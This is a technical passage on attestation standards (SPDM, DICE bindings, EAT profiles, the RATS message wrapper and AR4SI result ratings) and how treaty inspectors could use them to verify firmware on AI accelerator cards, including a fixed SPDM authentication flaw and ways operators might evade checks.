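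A joint inspection authority could use a spare slot for the installation certificates described in the section on DICE. With the inspectors present, the card would produce a certificate request, the authority would sign a certificate, and the inspectors would load it. These functions are optional in SPDM, so the parties would have to buy cards that support them. An operator might later be able to erase the slot, but could not forge the authority's signature on a replacement.

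Since version 1.3, a card can also use different keys in different slots. Slots 1 to 7 may then contain *generic* certificates, which need not identify the card. The authority would have to require its certificates to identify the card, or a valid signature from the slot might not show which card signed.

### Secure sessions

SPDM can also set up a *secure session*, in which the two devices agree on temporary keys and use them to encrypt later messages, protect them against alteration, or both. The Responder can require the Requester to prove its identity too, which is useful if a card should reveal its configuration only to an approved inspector's device.

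Other states can check the Evidence even if the session is encrypted. If the card signs measurements inside a session, the signature covers the decrypted messages, so anyone who receives those messages can verify it. If the measurements are unsigned, only the machine at the other end of the session can be sure they came from the card.

Some devices authenticate each other with a secret key that both received in the factory, which saves the work of public-key cryptography. This mode suits small components under one owner. It would be a poor choice for an inspection, because anyone who can check a message with the shared key could also have written it.

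### How two conforming cards can differ

DMTF makes only the three negotiation exchanges compulsory, along with some handling of errors and delays. Certificates, challenges, measurements and sessions are all optional. Both of these invented cards conform to SPDM 1.4:

| | Card A | Card B |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates and challenges | Yes | Yes |
| Measurements | Signed | Unsigned |
| Age of measurements | New for every request | Possibly from the last start |
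| Debug history | Yes | No |
| Signature algorithms | Two | One |

An inspectorate could check Card A's firmware remotely. Card B proves its identity, but the operator could change its measurements before they reach the inspectorate. As a partial remedy, the inspectorate could ask Card B to include a *measurement summary hash* in its answer to a challenge. The challenge signature covers this hash, which is computed over all the card's measurement blocks. The inspectorate could then request the unsigned blocks, compute the same hash and compare the two. But this wouldn't make the measurements any newer or supply the missing debug history.

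Shipped products also use only part of the standard. NVIDIA (2025) lists eight SPDM 1.1 requests, one hash algorithm and one signature algorithm for its network devices. The list includes signed measurements but not the flag for fresh measurements.

A treaty clause that only required a device to conform to SPDM would therefore be nearly as weak as one that required "attestation in accordance with RFC 9334". A useful clause would name a minimum version and require certificates, challenges, signed and fresh measurements, the device-mode block and specific algorithms. A Requester could check most of these from the card's first few responses.

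### From version 1.0 to version 1.4

| Version | First release | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2019 | Certificates, challenges and measurements |
| 1.1 | August 2020 | Secure sessions |
| 1.2 | December 2021 | Loading certificates after manufacture, and sending large messages in pieces |
| 1.3 | June 2023 | Multiple keys, event notification and hash-extended measurements |
| 1.4 | May 2025 | Post-quantum algorithms |

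Old versions stay in use for a long time. DMTF issued version 1.0.3 in April 2026 with the status "Stabilized". DMTF's free reference implementation, *libspdm*, supports all five versions, so an inspectorate could use it to communicate with cards of different ages, though it would receive less information from older cards.

Event notification could help with supervision between inspections. A Requester subscribes to certain kinds of events, and the card sends a message when one occurs. However, the subscription works only inside a session, and the card's session would normally be with the operator's machine.

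SPDM 1.4 supports two families of post-quantum signatures, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and one post-quantum method of agreeing on session keys, ML-KEM. All three are US standards. The new signatures are much longer than the 96 bytes of ECDSA P-384, a widely used elliptic-curve algorithm. ML-DSA signatures take 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, and SLH-DSA signatures take 7,856 to 49,856 bytes.

ML-DSA and ML-KEM rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so a new algorithm could weaken both standards. SLH-DSA relies on hashes instead, so an agreement meant to last for decades could require it as a backup, though its signatures are longer.

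SPDM 1.4 does not support *hybrid* signatures, which combine an old and a new algorithm so that a forger has to break both. Each connection uses only one signature algorithm. A card with both kinds of key could answer the inspectorate twice, once with each algorithm, and the inspectorate could require both answers to pass.

### Chinese algorithms

China has its own national cryptographic algorithms, and SPDM 1.4 supports the main ones:

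- SM2, for signatures and for agreeing on session keys
- SM3, for hashes
- SM4, for encrypting sessions

A Chinese accelerator could therefore run the whole exchange without a foreign algorithm. If it also had an ECDSA key, a Chinese inspectorate could offer it only SM2 and an American one could offer it only ECDSA. Each would get a signature its own government accepts, but the signatures would come from separate exchanges. To check the same transcript, both would have to accept the same algorithm.

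The hashes inside the measurement blocks could still cause a mismatch. The Requester does not send a list of acceptable hash algorithms for measurements, so the card's implementation determines which one is used. If a card reported an SM3 hash of its firmware to an inspectorate whose reference values are all SHA-384 hashes, the comparison would fail even if the firmware were approved. To prevent this, the parties' common list would need a hash of each approved version in every algorithm that the cards use.

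SM2 is an elliptic-curve algorithm, so a large quantum computer could break it. SPDM 1.4 includes no Chinese post-quantum replacement, but DMTF has left space in the messages for algorithms that other standards bodies define. China could use this space for its own algorithm, but other countries' inspectorates would then have to add that algorithm to their software.

### The ISO edition

ISO and IEC published their edition of SPDM, ISO/IEC 25706:2026, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*, on 2 February 2026. It combines version 1.3.1 of the main specification with companion documents, such as the one on sending SPDM over a server's internal management network. The contents list from DIN, the German standards institute, is consistent with this version because it has clauses on multiple keys and notifications, both of which Nelogal's *SPDM 1.3 and Beyond*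 lists among the additions in 1.3.

A treaty that cited only the ISO edition would therefore have a stable text but no post-quantum signatures. It would also miss the corrections DMTF released in versions 1.3.2 (September 2024) and 1.3.3 (December 2025). The parties could cite the ISO edition for the messages and list the algorithms and corrections in an annex that they could update without reopening the treaty.

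### What the formal analyses found

A protocol with so many options can have flaws that nobody notices by reading it. Cremers, Dax and Naska searched for such flaws in SPDM with Tamarin, a program that tries to prove a security property of a protocol model or find an attack. The attacker in their models can read, block, change and insert any message but cannot break the cryptography.

A 2023 study split SPDM into four separate models because the protocol was too complex to analyse all at once. One model covered device attestation. The other three covered sessions based on certificates, on public keys exchanged in the factory, and on a pre-shared secret key. The Tamarin prover proved the main security properties of each model, but these proofs did not cover an attacker who mixed the modes.

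In *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024) combined all the modes of SPDM 1.2 in one model with 71 rules, each describing a step that a device or an attacker can take. They checked 42 lemmas, or statements about the model. Using Tamarin, they found an attack on the pre-shared-key mode, although they had expected the combination to be secure.

In pre-shared-key mode, the Requester proves its identity by showing that it knows the factory secret, whereas in certificate mode it can remain anonymous. The attacker began a session in certificate mode and finished it with the closing message from pre-shared-key mode. The Responder did not track which mode the session was using, so it accepted the keys it had just agreed with the attacker as proof that the attacker knew the secret.

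Cremers and colleagues carried out the attack on DMTF's reference implementation, and a second implementation, written in Rust, had the same flaw. DMTF rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. It changed both the standard and the reference code so that the Responder records how the session began and rejects a closing message from another mode.

The researchers then added the fix to their model. Tamarin proved that both sides authenticate each other correctly in all three session modes when mutual authentication is in use, and that the attacker cannot learn the session keys. The proofs took less than three hours on a computing cluster, and the models are public.

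The flaw let an attacker pose to the card as a trusted controller. This could have been dangerous, because a card might accept commands from such a controller or reveal data to it. The flaw did not let anyone forge a signed measurement, because it affected how the card verified the Requester's identity, whereas the Requester uses the measurement signature to verify the card's.

In the corrected model, Tamarin proved the integrity of measurements, meaning that if a Requester accepts measurements from a particular device, that device sent exactly those measurements. This supports the claim that an operator who controls only the connection cannot change X to H. Whether X is the true hash of the running firmware still depends on the device's root of trust and on nobody having copied its private key.

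The proof also covers only a model of version 1.2, not the code in any product. It does not cover the multiple keys of version 1.3 or the post-quantum algorithms of version 1.4. Cremers and colleagues warn about vendor-defined requests, which let makers add their own messages to SPDM. A badly designed request could undo most of the proved guarantees, so inspectorates would need a full list of the vendor-defined requests each card accepts.

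## Joining DICE and SPDM: one evidence format for both

A card that uses both DICE and SPDM provides evidence in two places. Its boot certificates contain the hashes of its firmware layers, and its SPDM measurement blocks contain whatever the running firmware has measured. An inspectorate needs both to assess the card fully, but they have different layouts, so it would have to write comparison rules for each.

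The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG DICE Concise Evidence Binding for SPDM* (2024) defines a format that aligns SPDM measurements with DICE Evidence and CoRIM, the IETF's draft format for approved values. The group wrote it with DMTF's SPDM committee. Nelogal (2022) described the work in progress to storage engineers in *TCG DICE and DMTF SPDM Binding*. The listed contributors came from Arm, Broadcom, Dell, Fraunhofer SIT, Intel and Microsoft. None came from a Chinese company.

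The published version is 1.0, dated 17 January 2024. Some developers already refer to a version 1.1, so an agreement that cites the binding should specify the version.

### Matching the two vocabularies

DICE and SPDM have different names for many of the same things.

| DICE term | SPDM term | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Alias key | Leaf certificate key | Both mean the key at the end of the certificate chain |
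| DeviceID key | Device certificate key | Closely, but a DeviceID changes if layer 0 changes |
| Embedded certificate authority | Alias intermediate CA | Closely, but SPDM gives no guidance on how to construct its certificates |
| Evidence | Measurement block | Partly, because DICE Evidence is usually in certificates |
| Attester | Responder | Often the same component, but not always |
| Verifier | Requester | Often different machines |

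In SPDM, Requester and Responder are the two endpoints of a message exchange, while the RATS terms Attester and Verifier describe roles in appraising Evidence. A Requester may appraise the Evidence it receives or only forward it. In the data centre, the operator's management controller would be the Requester and the inspectorate would be the Verifier. A treaty clause requiring "the SPDM Requester" to verify the Evidence would therefore assign verification to the operator, the party under inspection.

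A lead Attester collects Evidence from other Attesters. The Trusted Computing Group uses the term both for a Responder that gathers the certificates of the DICE layers and for a Requester, such as a server's start-up firmware, that gathers Evidence from a plug-in card.

### The manifest at index 0xFD

The binding defines a format for SPDM's measurement manifest, which the card puts in the measurement block with index 0xFD, or 253 in decimal.

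The manifest begins with a table of contents. Its first three bytes encode a registered label, number 570, which software can use to determine how to parse the rest. A list of Evidence follows, along with two optional items: web addresses where a Verifier may find reference values or revocation lists, and the name of a profile with the maker's own conventions. An inspectorate can use the addresses for convenience, but it should rely on a downloaded file's signature rather than its source.

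A Requester can ask for the full manifest or only its hash. An inspectorate that already has the manifest can use the hash to confirm that the card still reports the same values. Cards must support the full manifest, but support for the hash is only recommended.

The Evidence in the list is normally *concise evidence*, which has its own label, 571. Its statements reuse CoRIM's record for reference values, so a Verifier can compare the two field by field:

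| Field | Chipmaker's reference values | Card's concise evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | "Example Chips", "A1", first firmware layer | "Example Chips", "A1", first firmware layer |
| Firmware hash | H | H |
| Security version | 7 or higher | 8 |
| Debug mode | Off | Off |

A plain measurement block identifies a part only by an index, but concise evidence uses the same vendor name, model or registered number as the reference values, so the Verifier can match the evidence to those values without the maker's documentation. An inspectorate could confirm that a part has an approved hash without knowing what the part does, so a successful match doesn't show that the inspectorate understands the card.

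Concise evidence can also include a part's public keys, the software files on it and the other parts it depends on. An optional field identifies by public key who may supply reference values for a measurement. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a Verifier that doesn't check this authorisation might accept incorrect values. But an inspectorate should treat the field only as a hint and check it against the list of authorised suppliers in its own policy.

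### Direct and indirect measurements

A *direct measurement* is in the manifest itself. An *indirect measurement* is in another block, and the manifest contains only that block's index. For example, if block 2 already contains the 48-byte hash of the main firmware, the manifest can point to block 2 instead of repeating the hash.

Reference values should not contain such pointers, so a Verifier cannot compare an indirect measurement with anything until somebody replaces the pointer with the value. The binding gives this job to a lead Attester:

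1. It reads the label at the start of the manifest to check that it can translate this format.
2. It finds the block that each pointer refers to.
3. It uses the block's value type to choose the right field. A hash goes in the hash field with the name of the algorithm that the card negotiated, and version numbers and security version numbers have fields of their own. Anything else, including the debug state, becomes raw data.
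4. It reverses the order of the bytes where necessary.
5. It sends the completed statements to the Verifier, either with the SPDM transcript or under its own signature.

A mistake in the byte order could let an outdated card pass. SPDM stores a security version number with its least significant byte first, while concise evidence puts the most significant byte first. Suppose the number takes eight bytes, the card has version 3 and the inspectorate requires 7 or higher. A lead Attester that did not reverse the bytes would report version 3 as about 216 quadrillion, which meets the requirement.

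The lead Attester should discard a pointer entry if the block it points to does not exist, if two entries point to the same block, or if two blocks would fill the same field. The Trusted Computing Group's sample seems to break the last rule. One of its records points to five blocks, but the standard conversion has only four fields for them, so at least two blocks must fill the same field. The sample doesn't specify a profile that would keep them separate.

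For an inspection, the choice between the transcript and a new signature matters most. If the lead Attester signs the translated values itself, its signature can replace the card's. The lead Attester would probably be the operator's controller, which could then change an unapproved hash X to H during translation. The agreement should require the original transcript so the inspectorate can check the card's signature and repeat the translation.

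*Evidence Transformations* (D'Amato, Draper and Smith, 2025), an IETF draft, gives the lead Attester less to do. The Requester sends the manifest to the Verifier unchanged. The Verifier then fetches from the Requester each block that the manifest points to, and converts it. This keeps the operator out of the conversion, but a block fetched later has a different signature from the manifest. An inspectorate could avoid that by having the Requester collect the manifest and all the blocks in one signed series at the start.

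### From boot certificates to a remote Verifier

The certificates of the three-layer card from the section on DICE contain hash 5D12 for the loader and E806 for the main firmware. The main firmware runs the SPDM Responder. It has also loaded a settings file that no certificate covers, so it measures the file and reports the hash, 27D9, in the manifest.

| Step | Governing document | Status |
|---|---|---|
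| 1. The card starts, and its layers issue certificates containing 5D12 and E806 | DICE Attestation Architecture and DICE Certificate Profiles | Published; new versions in public review since July 2026 |
| 2. The main firmware measures the settings and puts 27D9 in the manifest | Concise Evidence Binding | Published |
| 3. The operator's controller sends a nonce and collects the certificates and signed measurements | SPDM | Published, with an ISO/IEC edition |
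| 4. A lead Attester replaces any pointers with values | Concise Evidence Binding | Published, but mostly as recommendations |
| 5. **The controller sends the Evidence to the inspectorate** | **None** | **Outside the binding's scope** |
| 6. The inspectorate's Verifier converts the Evidence into one internal form | Draft by D'Amato and colleagues | Expired in April 2026 |
| 7. The Verifier compares the Evidence with reference values | CoRIM | Draft in last call |
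| 8. The Verifier reaches a verdict | The inspectorate's appraisal policy | For the parties to write |

As with any layered Attester, the Verifier has to check the values in order: 5D12 first, then E806, then 27D9.

A card might also report E806 twice, in a certificate and in a measurement block. The binding discourages this and tells the Verifier to ignore the duplicate, but it gives no rule for two values that disagree. The certificate is the better source because the loader measured the main firmware before starting it, whereas the firmware may have supplied its own measurement in the block. An inspectorate should still treat a disagreement as a reason to investigate.

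The inspectorate must also get its nonce to the controller before the exchange begins, in the opposite direction to step 5. The Trusted Computing Group leaves any protocol or programming interface between an SPDM Requester and a remote Verifier out of scope. One server maker could therefore send inspectors a full transcript while another sent translated values without the card's signature, even if both servers contained identical cards that follow the binding exactly.

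Three other documents cover parts of the gap. One is Sun's design for OpenBMC, open-source software for server management controllers. The design uses Redfish, DMTF's interface for managing servers over a network. Redfish already has a data structure for SPDM attestation, so an administrator can request a component's Evidence through it. Inspectors could use Redfish only if the operator gave them access to its management network or agreed to relay their requests.

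*An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes a token that can carry a card's certificates, measurements, nonces and signature to an outside Verifier. The token is an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), the IETF's format for signed claims. If it includes the card's signature, it also includes the record that the card signed, so an inspectorate could file a single token and give it to a second state to check.

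The token was designed for protected virtual machines to check a device before using it, and it fits the binding imperfectly. Its list of measurements accepts only index numbers 1 to 239, so the manifest at 253 has no entry of its own, and a Verifier would have to extract it from the signed record. The draft also allows a lead Attester to check the card's identity itself and repackage the claims, in which case inspectors would receive the operator's conclusion. The RATS working group has adopted the draft by Poirier and colleagues and replaced it with a working-group draft.

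The third document, the Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token*, gives the operator the smallest role. The Open Compute Project is an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware. Under its profile, the card puts its concise evidence in a token and signs the token itself. The token must also contain a nonce and the debug status. A controller can forward the token over SPDM or another protocol but cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

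This profile fixes one signature algorithm, ECDSA P-384, so an inspectorate whose government required China's SM2 could not use it. It also makes every certificate in the chain optional except the signing key's own. The agreement would have to require the full chain, or the inspectorate might not see the boot certificates that show which firmware holds the key.

The conversion in step 6 needs correction before anyone relies on it. D'Amato and colleagues set CoRIM's "is-debug" value to false when a DICE certificate shows that debugging is on, and to true when it is off. Their rule for SPDM hashes covers type numbers that the draft itself defines as raw data, so a normal firmware hash would match no rule. They also give the manifest's label as hexadecimal 570, which is 1,392 in decimal, but the registered number is decimal 570. These are probably slips, but an inspectorate that programmed the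 debug rule as written would pass a card in debug mode that another inspectorate failed.

### What a card can leave out

A card can conform to SPDM without following the binding. SPDM does not require a manifest, so a maker can report everything in plain measurement blocks. The maker can also put a manifest of its own design at index 0xFD. Even the binding only recommends that a manifest contain concise evidence, because the table of contents can hold other formats. An agreement would have to make this a requirement.

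SPDM 1.1 introduced a *device certificate model* that is incompatible with DICE because its chain ends with the device's own certificate, leaving no place for the certificates that DICE layers issue at each start. Version 1.2 added the *alias certificate model*, which the Trusted Computing Group treats as equivalent to the DICE chain. A card with SPDM 1.1 can still follow the binding if it uses DICE's own model, but an agreement could avoid the problem by requiring version 1.2 or later, as D'Amato and colleagues do.

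The binding closes one gap in SPDM by making certificates and signed measurements compulsory. This would exclude Card B from the earlier example, because its measurements were unsigned. But the binding does not require new measurements for every request, and it only recommends the functions that a joint inspection authority would need for requesting and loading new certificates.

Reference values can also cause a format mismatch. The US National Security Agency's guide *TCG Component RIM* describes the Trusted Computing Group's older SWID and CoSWID manifests for hardware components, which have their own extensions for SPDM. Concise evidence can include CoSWID data, but if a chipmaker supplied only an XML file of SWID tags, the inspectorate would have to convert it before comparing it with the evidence.

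### Which products use the binding

There is little public evidence of products that use the format. D'Amato and colleagues include a section on implementations but name none. The Open Compute Project intends its profile for accelerators, hard drives and other chips. This shows that the data-centre industry is interested, but not that any such device is on sale.

OpenPRoT's *SPDM* is closer to a product. It is a chapter of an open specification for the firmware of a platform root of trust, the component that anchors a server's security. Devices that follow it must support either an EAT or the binding's manifest, and must be able to take fresh measurements. This is stricter on freshness than the binding, but an inspectorate's software would need to read both formats because devices can use either.

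The verifier would also have to look for the token in two places. OpenPRoT puts it in block 0xF0 if a device has no manifest, while D'Amato and colleagues expect it in block 0xFD. Index 0xF0 is in the range that DMTF reserves for itself, so a later version of SPDM could give that block another meaning.

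## EAT, the message wrapper and attestation results: how common the formats are

OpenPRoT, the Open Compute Project and Poirier and colleagues all use the IETF's Entity Attestation Token (EAT). Sharing this format would only partly let inspectors read cards from every maker in the same way, because EAT leaves most of a token's content to the product's designer.

### What a token contains

The IETF published EAT as RFC 9711, a standards-track document, in April 2025. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) describes a token as a set of claims about an "entity", which can be a device, one of its parts or a piece of software. A card can use a token for its Evidence, and a Verifier can use one for its attestation result.

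A token can use either JSON or CBOR. JSON gives each claim a name and CBOR gives it a number, so the nonce is "eat_nonce" in JSON and 10 in CBOR. In JSON, the example card might report these invented claims:

```
{
  "eat_profile": "2.999.1",
  "eat_nonce": "egXk1Qm0T5w",
  "ueid": "AXb0c9KfL2mRw7TzPq5uYhE",
  "oemid": 99001,
  "hwmodel": "x8Kd",
  "dbgstat": "disabled-since-boot",
  "uptime": 3456000,
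  "measurements": [[258, "(record containing hash H)"]]
}
```

A real token has an encoded record in place of the bracketed words. The card then adds the name of the signature algorithm and a signature over all the claims.

| Claim | What it reports |
|---|---|
| eat_profile | Which set of rules the token follows |
| eat_nonce | The checker's nonce, or several nonces |
| ueid | A permanent identifier for this one device, unique worldwide |
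| oemid | The hardware's manufacturer |
| hwmodel | The product |
| dbgstat | One of five debug states |
| uptime | Seconds since the last start |
| measurements | Records that the device has made of its own software, each with a number for the record's format |

The nonce claim can hold several nonces, so two inspectorates could each supply one and then check the same token. The uptime would help them judge how old a measurement is. The uptime here is 3,456,000 seconds, or 40 days, so if the card measures its firmware only at start-up, the hash is 40 days old.

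The model claim may be less useful than it looks, because each manufacturer decides how finely to divide its models. An agreement might treat two variants of an accelerator differently, perhaps because one has faster links to other chips, but both variants might report the same model.

The debug states are "enabled", "disabled", "disabled since boot", "disabled permanently" and "disabled fully and permanently". Lundblade and colleagues made this list impossible to extend so that everyone would use the same five. The list is clearer than DICE's five places to report debugging, but it leaves out some detail. "Disabled permanently" still lets the manufacturer turn debugging on. None of the states records whether debugging was ever on before the last start, which SPDM's device-mode block can report.

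A token for a whole server can contain a *submodule* for each card. Submodules inherit nothing from the server's token, so a claim that debugging is off on the server does not apply to its cards. Each card has to report its own state. A card with its own signing key can supply a complete signed token as its submodule.

EAT also has a claim for latitude and longitude, which might interest the parties to an agreement that restricts where chips may go. The format gives the card a standard way to report a position but does not prove that the card is there.

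### Signatures

EAT uses two existing standards for signatures, COSE for CBOR and JOSE for JSON, and places no new restrictions on algorithms. COSE can attach several signatures to one message, which Lundblade and colleagues mention as a way to introduce post-quantum signatures. If COSE supported the necessary algorithms, multiple signatures could also let an American and a Chinese inspectorate check the same token, each with an algorithm its own government accepts. SPDM would require separate exchanges.

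The RFC is less clear about unsigned tokens. It requires every token to be protected against forgery and alteration, but its chapter on profiles lists "no protection" as an option and allows every combination that the underlying standards allow. The RFC also permits authentication codes based on a shared secret key. An agreement should therefore explicitly require public-key signatures.

### Why a token needs a profile

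RFC 9711 doesn't require a token to include any particular claim. Suppose two cards run the same firmware. One sends the claims above in CBOR, and the other sends JSON with a timestamp, the software name "Accelerator firmware", version "3.1", and a hash in a claim that the card's maker invented. Both tokens are valid, but they have no claims in common, and the inspectorate can't find the second card's hash without the maker's documentation.

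Software that receives a token must by default ignore any claim it does not recognize, which lets makers add claims without breaking older Verifiers. But if the second maker had also invented a claim meaning "maintenance access is open", the inspectorate's software would ignore it and might pass the card.

A *profile* narrows the choices EAT allows for a particular use. Lundblade and colleagues list twelve issues that a profile should address, including the encoding, the algorithms, how to find the right verification key, how to prove freshness and which claims must appear. A *full profile* settles enough of these that a receiver can decode, verify and check the freshness of every token from a sender that follows the same profile. This is roughly syntactic interoperability, as the receiver need not be able to interpret every claim. As with CoRIM, the document that defines a profile need not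 be public.

Measurements are the hardest claims to standardise. Lundblade and colleagues accept that what a system measures, and how, depends on its hardware and software, so nobody can standardise this across all platforms. The recipient has to ask whoever designed the measurement system. An IETF draft on "measured components", at version 12 in February 2026, would at least give each measured item a common structure, so Verifiers could look for the hash in the same place.

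Even with a shared token format, they would still need separate reference values for each maker. *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Fossati, 2026), for example, defines a format for the reference values and keys that a Verifier needs for Evidence from Arm's system for protecting virtual machines.

### Two profiles compared

RFC 9711 includes a complete profile, the Constrained Device Standard Profile, which suits many devices with little memory or processing power. Poirier and colleagues define another, the Device Assignment Token, for *confidential computing*, in which hardware protects a running program or virtual machine from the computer's owner. RFC 9783 defines another profile, Arm's PSA token.

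| | Constrained Device Standard Profile | Device Assignment Token (June 2026 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | CBOR in one fixed form | CBOR with some variation |
| Signature | One, on the token | One, on the token or on a wrapper around it |
| Algorithms | Receivers must accept three types of ECDSA | Common algorithms recommended |
| Freshness | A new nonce for every request | A nonce or an epoch identifier |
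| Required content besides the nonce | None | The profile's name and at least one device |

One program could probably decode both kinds of token, but it would not find the same information in them. A token containing only a nonce conforms to the constrained-device profile. The Device Assignment Token contains more about an accelerator, because every SPDM device in it must supply measurements, certificates or both, but the card's own signature on the measurements is optional.

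Poirier and colleagues also allow the token to include older devices that cannot attest. The entry for such a device contains little more than its vendor and device numbers, and owners can keep using the device until they replace it. In an inspection, the operator could exploit this by listing a tampered card as an older device. The token would have a valid signature even though the card had not attested. An agreement that used this token should forbid such entries for accelerators.

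Neither profile allows several nonces or several signatures on one token, although both options would help states share Evidence. The June draft appears to be only a partial profile by RFC 9711's definition, because it lets a sender choose an algorithm that a given receiver may not support. RFC 9711 forbids using the "eat_profile" claim to identify a partial profile, but the draft uses it that way. The working group may correct this in its own version.

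### The message wrapper

An inspectorate would receive other material besides tokens, possibly including SPDM transcripts from a server, CoRIM files from a chipmaker and results from another state's laboratory. The Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW) puts all of these in the same kind of envelope. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9999 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (2026) announced it as a proposed standard on 14 July.

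In the last draft before publication, Birkholz, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *RATS Conceptual Messages Wrapper (CMW)*, define a *record* with up to three fields:

- the type, which is a registered name or number for the format of the contents
- the value, which is the message itself
- an optional indicator of what kind of message it is

The indicator is a sum in which reference values count as 1, Endorsements as 2, Evidence as 4, attestation results as 8 and appraisal policies as 16. A CoRIM file with both reference values and Endorsements is marked 3. The indicator would help with the conflict between the IETF's vocabulary and the Trusted Computing Group's, since a file marked 1 contains reference values in the IETF's sense. If a file is marked 3, the inspectorate still has to look inside to see which entries are reference values and which are Endorsements.

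A *collection* holds several wrapped messages, each with its own label. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a server in which separate components attest to the main processor, a network card and a GPU, perhaps in three different formats. A collection can contain other collections and mix Evidence with results or reference values.

An inspectorate could use a collection as a case file containing a card's Evidence, the chipmaker's CoRIM file, the appraisal policy and the result, and send it to another state that wanted to repeat the appraisal. The policy would be the difficult item, because the wrapper has a label for policies but the IETF has no standard format for them.

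The wrapper can also be placed inside a token, in a claim called "cmw", or inside a certificate, certificate request or revocation list, in an X.509 extension. The Trusted Computing Group recommends marking DICE extensions as critical, but Birkholz and colleagues advise against doing so for the wrapper's extension in most cases. They make an exception where older software might otherwise bypass an important control, and an agreement could rely on that exception.

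The Trusted Computing Group has its own wrapper for DICE certificates, with the same name as the IETF's but a different identifier. It supports only some of what the IETF's wrapper does and cannot hold a collection. Software that reads certificates of both kinds, those with the Trusted Computing Group's wrapper and those with the IETF's, has to recognise both wrappers.

Wrapping a message does not protect it. Birkholz and colleagues describe how to sign a wrapper but do not require it, and they leave the security of the contents to the Attester. If one of eight cards in a server ran unapproved firmware, the operator could replace that card's Evidence in an unsigned collection with Evidence from a clean card in another building. Lundblade and colleagues warn about the same substitution when a device sends several tokens side by side, and recommend nesting them inside one signed token. In an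 inspection, nesting helps only if the operator does not control the outer signature. Recording each card's key at installation would be safer.

RFC 9999 gives inspectors a common way to unwrap a message and identify its type. It leaves the meaning of the message to other standards and its appraisal to the Verifier. A maker could comply fully with the RFC while wrapping a secret format of its own, and an inspectorate without the maker's software would learn little more than the format's name.

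Both RFCs are still receiving corrections. An edition of RFC 9711 incorporates six verified errata, and reports of five more possible errors appeared on the IETF mailing list around the start of October 2026. The list also includes a verified correction to RFC 9999 from less than three months after that RFC's publication. An agreement that cites either document should specify which corrections apply.

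### A common scale for results

The RATS architecture gives standard results priority over standard Evidence. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI), propose a standard of this kind. Under their draft, a Verifier can rate an Attester in eight categories:

| Category | What the Verifier judges |
|---|---|
| Instance identity | Whether it recognises this particular device and believes it uncompromised |
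| Hardware | Whether the hardware and firmware are genuine and free of known flaws |
| Executables | Whether only approved programs and files are in memory |
| Configuration | Whether the settings expose known vulnerabilities |
| File system | Whether only approved files are present |
| Runtime opaque | Whether outsiders can see into the device's memory |
| Storage opaque | Whether the device encrypts its stored secrets |
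| Sourced data | Whether the data it uses comes from trustworthy devices |

Each rating is a whole number from −128 to 127, in one of four tiers:

| Tier | Standard values | Non-standard values |
|---|---|---|
| None (no conclusion) | −1, 0, 1 | – |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 |

The Verifier gives one rating per category and must choose it from the worst tier that applies. A Relying Party that does not recognize a rating's number can use its tier instead.

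Suppose the example card supplies DICE certificates and SPDM measurements, while another maker's accelerator supplies a TPM's record of its start-up. The Verifier needs different software and reference values for each. If it finds no problems, it might rate both cards 2 for identity, 2 for hardware and 3 for executables, where 3 means that only approved programs loaded during start-up. The inspectorate could then apply one rule to both cards, such as requiring all three ratings to be affirming.

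The result no longer shows which approved firmware either card was running. If a chipmaker withdrew one release a week later, the inspectorate could not tell from its stored ratings which cards to recheck. Debugging has no category of its own and would presumably count under configuration, where one number might have to cover several problems. The ratings also cannot show that the Verifier left out a check, such as the nonce check in Sokolov's test of Veraison.

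Voit and colleagues expect a Verifier to publish the types of evaluation it performs, but it does not have to prove how it reached a particular rating. It may attach supplementary Evidence, so an agreement could require every result to include the firmware hashes and the policy name. A companion IETF draft, *EAT Attestation Results*, defines a token that carries the ratings with enough context for an auditor to reconstruct the circumstances of the appraisal. That draft was at version 3 in March 2026.

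People could also disagree about what the categories mean. An accelerator's main firmware could count as hardware, a category that includes firmware, or as an executable loaded into memory. *AR4SI and EAR*, a set of slides from an IETF working-group meeting, lists whether to split the executables category between start-up and later operation as an open topic. Voit and colleagues include tables showing how to rate security chips such as TPMs, protected processes and protected virtual machines, but none for accelerator cards. Somebody would have to write one before two laboratories could be expected to rate the same card alike.

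Even with such a table, the laboratories could agree about a firmware flaw and still reach different verdicts. In the hardware category, 32 means genuine equipment with known vulnerabilities, and 96 means recognised equipment that the Verifier considers untrustworthy. The choice between them would depend on each laboratory's policy, though AR4SI would at least show where the verdicts differed.

### Tying a result to the right card

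If a card carries its own result, as in the passport model, an operator might present a clean card's result for a tampered one. Voit and colleagues combine the two RATS models to prevent this. With a joint laboratory as the first Verifier, the procedure would be:

1. The card sends fresh Evidence to the laboratory.
2. The laboratory returns signed ratings that identify the card's key.
3. The inspectorate sends the card a new nonce.
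4. The card signs the nonce together with the laboratory's signature, and can add any new Evidence.
5. The inspectorate checks both signatures and the time between them.

The inspectorate learns that the card holding the key is the one the laboratory rated, without having to see all the original Evidence. A second state could repeat steps 3 to 5 with its own nonce.

One weakness of the procedure is that the operator could change the firmware between the two signatures, after step 2. If that interval is long or uncertain, Voit and colleagues have the inspectorate discard the ratings. Fresh measurements in step 4 would be a stronger safeguard, but the inspectorate would then need to understand some of the Evidence.

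AR4SI is some way from being a standard. The privacy and security sections of version 10, dated 18 May 2026, contain only placeholder text. The working group had planned to submit the draft for last call in April. Version 10 was due to expire on 19 November 2026, and no version 11 appears to have followed. The group may not have abandoned the draft, since version 9 also expired, in February, and version 10 followed three months later. An agreement could use the eight categories now, but it would have to copy them into its own text.

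### Profiles for AI accelerators and workloads

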